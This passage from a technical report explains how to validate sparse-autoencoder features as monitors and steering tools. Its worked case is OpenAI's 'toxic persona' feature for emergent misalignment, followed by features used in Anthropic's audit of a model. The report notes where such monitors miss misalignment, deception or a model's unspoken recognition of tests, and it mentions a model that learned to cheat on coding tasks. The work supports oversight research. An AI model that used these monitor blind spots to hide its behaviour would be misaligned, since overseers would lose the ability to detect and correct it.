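| Explanation score | Steering success | Wang and colleagues: agreement of 0.298 between dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook: 0.060 and 0.144 between features | Weak |
| Reappearance rate | Steering success | Jedryszek and Crook: both rose after a penalty that also killed most features | Suggestive, with no direct evidence on side effects |
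| Decoder crowding | Coefficient needed | Khan and colleagues: up to −0.546 in Gemma, weaker in Llama, absent or reversed in Qwen3 | Moderate in some layers |
| Decoder crowding | Effect stability and collateral spread | Duan: more features moved in GPT-2, less stable effects in Pythia | Moderate in two small models |
| Several weight and activation statistics together | Effect stability and collateral spread | Duan: correlations of 0.38 to 0.63, but selection improved both outcomes only in GPT-2 | Moderate, and needs fitting to each dictionary |
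| Output score | Steering success | Arad and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues: higher AxBench scores after selection | Fairly strong |
| Change in token confidence | Steering success | Wang and colleagues: higher scores than selection by output score on three models | Fairly strong, from one study |
| Size of the coefficient | Loss of general ability | O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic: larger losses at higher strengths | Strong, but the safe range differs between models and methods |

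## Running the tests in order on one feature

The fastest of these tests takes seconds and the slowest takes a full training run, so it makes sense to run them from fastest to slowest and stop when a failure rules out the intended use. Many failures rule out only one use, so the tester should first write down the intended use, the expected concept or effect, and the result that would count as a pass. A tester who decides these afterwards can interpret almost any result favorably.

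### The order of the tests

| Test | Needed for | Approximate cost for one feature | If the feature fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count firings on text like that of the intended use | Monitoring | One pass over ten million tokens, which covers the whole dictionary | Retest on text that contains the concept; if it stays silent, discard it as a monitor |
| Output score | Steering | Six seconds | Try other features first |
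| Nearest neighbours, and matches in other released dictionaries | Both | Minutes | Test the related features as a group |
| Explanation score, with baselines | Monitoring | 17 cents | Rewrite the description and score it on new passages |
| Labelled texts, with a probe for comparison | Monitoring | Six hours of labelling | Narrow the label, add related features or use the probe |
| Ablation and steering, with controls | Steering | 1,600 short outputs | Discard it for steering |
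| General ability at the chosen coefficient | Steering | A few benchmark runs | Lower the coefficient and retest, or discard it |
| Retraining from other seeds | Claims about the model itself | One training run per observation | Claim only that the feature works in this dictionary |
| Final trial | Both | Hundreds to tens of thousands of runs | Narrow the use or discard it |

The 17 cents pays for 14 draws of examples, at the price per feature that Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection. Each draw is scored twice, once with the feature's own description and once with another feature's. The steering figure is based on testing 14 coefficients on five prompts, then the best coefficient on five new prompts. That takes 75 outputs for the feature and 75 for each of 20 control directions, for a total of 1,575.

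The labelling estimate is a minimum. If a feature raises no false alarms on 300 harmless texts, its false-positive rate is probably below 1%. If it catches all of 29 real cases, its recall is probably above 90%, because a feature with 90% recall would catch all 29 just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). At a minute per text, labelling these 329 texts takes about five and a half hours. A monitor for a rare condition needs a much lower false-positive rate, which requires testing on many more harmless texts.

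A low output score alone shouldn't rule out using a feature for steering, because a feature can change the model's behaviour without favouring any fixed word. After any change to a label, threshold or group of features, the retest should use texts that weren't used to make the change.

### Which thresholds rest on evidence

Some thresholds can be calculated from how common a concept is and how harmful misses and false alarms are. These include how often a useful detector must fire and how many false alarms are acceptable. If a feature never fires in a sample, the sample size gives an upper limit on its firing rate, provided the sample resembles the real text.

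Experiments support a few others, but mostly in narrow settings. Selecting features by output score improved steering on AxBench, but the results don't favour any particular cut-off. The 14 draws for explanation scoring come from one small model. Carrying an ablation over to a retrained dictionary requires, by algebra, a decoder cosine of at least 0.87, and the best fitted threshold on image models was 0.96.

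The other thresholds are conventions. They include a cosine of 0.7 for a match, ten million tokens without activating for a dead feature, activating on 10% of tokens for a dense one, and a 95% reappearance rate for a stable one. Nobody has shown that a feature just above one of these thresholds is safer to use than one just below it. It is better to report the measured value than only a pass, so readers can apply their own threshold.

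No general threshold exists for acceptable damage to the model's abilities. A company might accept a two-point drop on a maths test in a customer-service model but not in a tutoring model, so it has to set the limit for each use.

### How many runs the final trial needs

The final trial tests the feature as it will be used, with the same model, dictionary, kind of prompt, and steering coefficient or alarm threshold. Suppose a model steered to refuse dangerous requests produces no harmful output in 300 runs. If the true rate of harmful outputs were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful outputs in a million runs.

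Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a harmful output. If one of the 300 runs produces a harmful output, the upper limit on the rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Repeated runs on the same prompt give less evidence than runs on different prompts. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 prompts, and each prompt either always or never leads to harm, the trial has only 30 independent observations. The upper limit on the share of harmful prompts is then 9.5%. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful outputs, the limit for 300 independent runs also rises, from 1% to about 1.25%.

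### Published procedures

Bal ranks four levels of validation by the strength of the causal evidence:

1. The feature's decoder direction matches a known or probed direction.
2. The feature fires when the concept is present.
3. Ablating it affects the concept much more than other things.
4. Steering with it, in the correct direction, does the same.

The direction match takes the least work, but it is least reliable where people need it most. In Bal's artificial network, the correlation between a feature's cosine and the logarithm of its ablation specificity was 0.86 in a good dictionary and only 0.47 in a degraded one. In a published dictionary for GPT-2, one feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts Bal tried, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Someone searching for a cryptography feature by direction alone would have picked it without learning that it was also the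 closest match for astronomy.

For deployment, Bal advises treating a feature's activation only as a reason for closer review, alongside filters on the model's output, and never letting it trigger an automatic action. A feature needs to be validated for its intended use, which is reading for a monitor and writing for steering. Users should repeat the validation whenever they retrain the dictionary, and pin the versions of the model and dictionary they tested. Results can also differ between operating systems. With the same version of the training library, Bal counted three matched features in the degraded dictionary that never fired on their input on Linux, and four on Windows. The extra feature was close to both the matching threshold and the TopK cut-off.

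This advice is sound, but the four levels aren't enough for a monitor because none of them measures how often the feature fires when the concept is absent. A feature that fired on half of all harmless messages could still pass the firing test.

Munigety's procedure fills this gap with five stages: writing down hypotheses and pass criteria, extracting features, testing them causally, testing them on changed inputs, and measuring error rates and costs in use. Munigety's tests on GPT-2 also support judging a feature separately for monitoring and steering. Ablating a name's feature cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.89 on the original sentences but only 0.42 on reworded ones, although the features still fired at 80% to 90% of their earlier strength. For the name Sid, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A feature can therefore remain a good detector after a change of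 wording that makes it useless for steering.

The model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with 15 of these features ablated together. The features that distinguished their names most sharply tended to have smaller effects when ablated (correlation −0.56), though with only ten features this could be chance. Either way, the most selective features may not be the most influential.

Munigety treats features as candidates until they pass a causal test. That standard is right for steering and for claims about how the model works, but too strict for monitoring, because a feature can help detect a behavior without causing it. In Munigety's results, the features' AUC stayed at 1.00 when their ablation effects halved.

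*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field needs shared guidelines, which researchers should keep revising on a public platform that also holds replications and negative results. Its opening example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because of their methods.

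For sparse autoencoders, Lan and colleagues' draft guideline is to check a feature's recall and use interventions to find out whether absorption explains its misses. Their more general draft guidelines are to use random baselines and held-out data, and to report negative cases. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. The warning also applies to the order of tests above, which nobody has tried as a whole on a large set of features. Each step has some evidence behind it, but it isn't known how many bad features would pass all of them.

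### How OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature

One feature from research on emergent misalignment has enough published results to show how the tests work in practice. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for features behind this change in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

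They trained a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model, with 64 active at each token. They then ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on nine datasets of bad advice or insecure code, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector. For the 40 features that caused the most misaligned answers, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

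The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by rise in activation and first by steering effect. When the researchers ranked features on the fine-tuning examples instead of the test prompts, it came 58th. So they would still have short-listed it without any test for misalignment, but they would have needed another way to recognise it on that list.

Several kinds of evidence support the feature's label. On ordinary text, the feature fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters, and its decoder direction points to words such as "killing" and "executions". In chats, it fires on prompts that try to get round the model's rules by giving it a new character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls it the "misaligned persona" feature. The evidence supports this broader label less well, because steering with the feature produced illegal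 recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with other features could produce those errors.

### What steering it up and down did

Steering GPT-4o with the feature raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%. That share was 56% to 71% for the models fine-tuned on bad advice in maths, science, health or car repair, and 20% for the one fine-tuned on insecure code. Steering with this one feature therefore reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning.

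The researchers don't report steering with random directions, but the other candidate features are a reasonable control. The second-strongest feature, for sarcastic advice, reached 43%, and the tenth-strongest reached only 6%. Most features whose activation had also risen therefore had little effect, so steering GPT-4o strongly is not enough to explain the 57%. That figure is also far too high to be a lucky result among 1,000 candidates.

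Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI says this worked almost completely on the model trained on insecure code but not on the one trained on bad legal advice. It also calls steering a "blunt instrument", because steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or made them end abruptly.

Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning also weakens other features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, raising some of these weakened features made misaligned models behave well again. Lowering many of the most effective ones in the original model did little to make it misaligned. An effect from steering a feature in one direction is therefore poor evidence of an effect in the other.

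Later work supports the general finding. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception in four open models. Steering a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering also brought misaligned models close to normal. This doesn't show that OpenAI's feature would reappear with another seed, because the models and dictionaries are different.

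### How well it told misaligned models from others

In the main experiments, the rise in the feature's average activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The experiments covered code and eight kinds of advice, with one correct dataset for each, making 9 good datasets. There were 17 bad ones: an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong version of each kind of advice, and one dataset of insecure code. If each dataset counts as one independent case, perfect separation is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 16% and a false-alarm rate of up to 28%. Nine of the bad datasets had also helped to select the feature, so its success on those is weaker evidence.

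The feature did worse on models fine-tuned on human-written data. One of these models gave misaligned answers 7.4% of the time, but the feature was not very active in any of them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues argue that this is a different problem, because 27% of that model's answers were incoherent and the bad ones were less clearly malicious. That is plausible, but a monitor for emergent misalignment would still not catch every kind of misalignment.

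The feature also fired in models that showed no misalignment on the 44 prompts. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature's activation rose but the misalignment score stayed at 0%. The score rose only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the usual prompts but was more deceptive on other tests. Whether such cases are false alarms or early warnings depends on what the monitor is for. The monitor is also most useful in these cases, since anyone can find an obviously misaligned model by reading its answers.

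When used to classify individual prompts, the feature separated persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The researchers give no error rates at a fixed threshold. If activations on persona jailbreaks and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.96 would mean a false-positive rate of about 20% at a recall of 95%, or a recall of about 56% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Real activations probably don't fit that assumption exactly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

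### The verdict on the persona feature

| Test | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on relevant text | Yes, but no activation density | Passed |
| Returns with another seed, size or design | None given | Not reported |
| Description predicts firing | Description from strong examples, without a score or baselines | Not reported |
| Detects persona jailbreaks | AUC of 0.96 and 0.93, without error rates | Passed for ranking |
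| Separates misaligned models from aligned ones | Perfect on synthetic data, inactive on human data | Passed on synthetic data only |
| Does at least as well as a probe | None given | Not reported |
| Steering up causes misalignment | From 0% to 57% | Passed |
| Steering down removes it | Nearly complete for insecure code, incomplete for legal advice | Passed in part |
| General ability survives steering | Up to 10% incoherent answers, no ability benchmarks | Not reported |

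For monitoring, the feature is good enough to compare a fine-tuned GPT-4o with the original on the same prompts, and to send the fine-tuned model for closer review if the feature's activation has risen. Given the human-data results, low activation isn't enough to rule out a problem. The feature also isn't ready to flag individual conversations, because that would require measuring its recall and false-positive rate on real traffic and comparing it with a probe.

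For steering, the feature passes as a research tool for causing misalignment, but not yet as a way to repair a model in use. Its effect is incomplete on at least one fine-tuned model, and nobody has reported what a repaired model loses in maths or general knowledge. Further training is also a simpler remedy, at least for insecure code, where about 120 correct examples almost eliminated the misalignment.

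The 0% score for unsteered GPT-4o needs the same caution as the result of any final trial. If the 44 prompts were a random sample of similar prompts, the model could still give misaligned answers on up to about 7% of all such prompts.

### Features in a laboratory's audit

Anthropic used features to assess the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in the system card published with the model in 2026. According to the summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a dictionary on a layer about two thirds of the way through a post-trained version of the model. It then chose features by gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. These had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

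Gradient attribution takes a feature's activation into account, unlike the ranking by direction alone in Tiwari and colleagues' deception experiment. But it is still an estimate, and it doesn't show whether the feature's label is right or detect a feature that should have fired and didn't. An active "avoiding suspicion" feature is a reason to read a transcript closely, but inactivity is only weak evidence that the model wasn't hiding anything.

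The audit also included interventions. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked in the model's activity for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, then studied the effect of suppressing those representations. In a follow-up to the persona research, OpenAI chose features by attribution, then lowered each one in a misaligned model and raised it in a model that showed no misalignment. Many of the features changed the model's behaviour. Both laboratories therefore tested what the features did instead of relying on their labels. The labelled detection test matters just as much for an audit, because auditors mostly read features and need to know how often a feature stays inactive when the thing it should detect is present.
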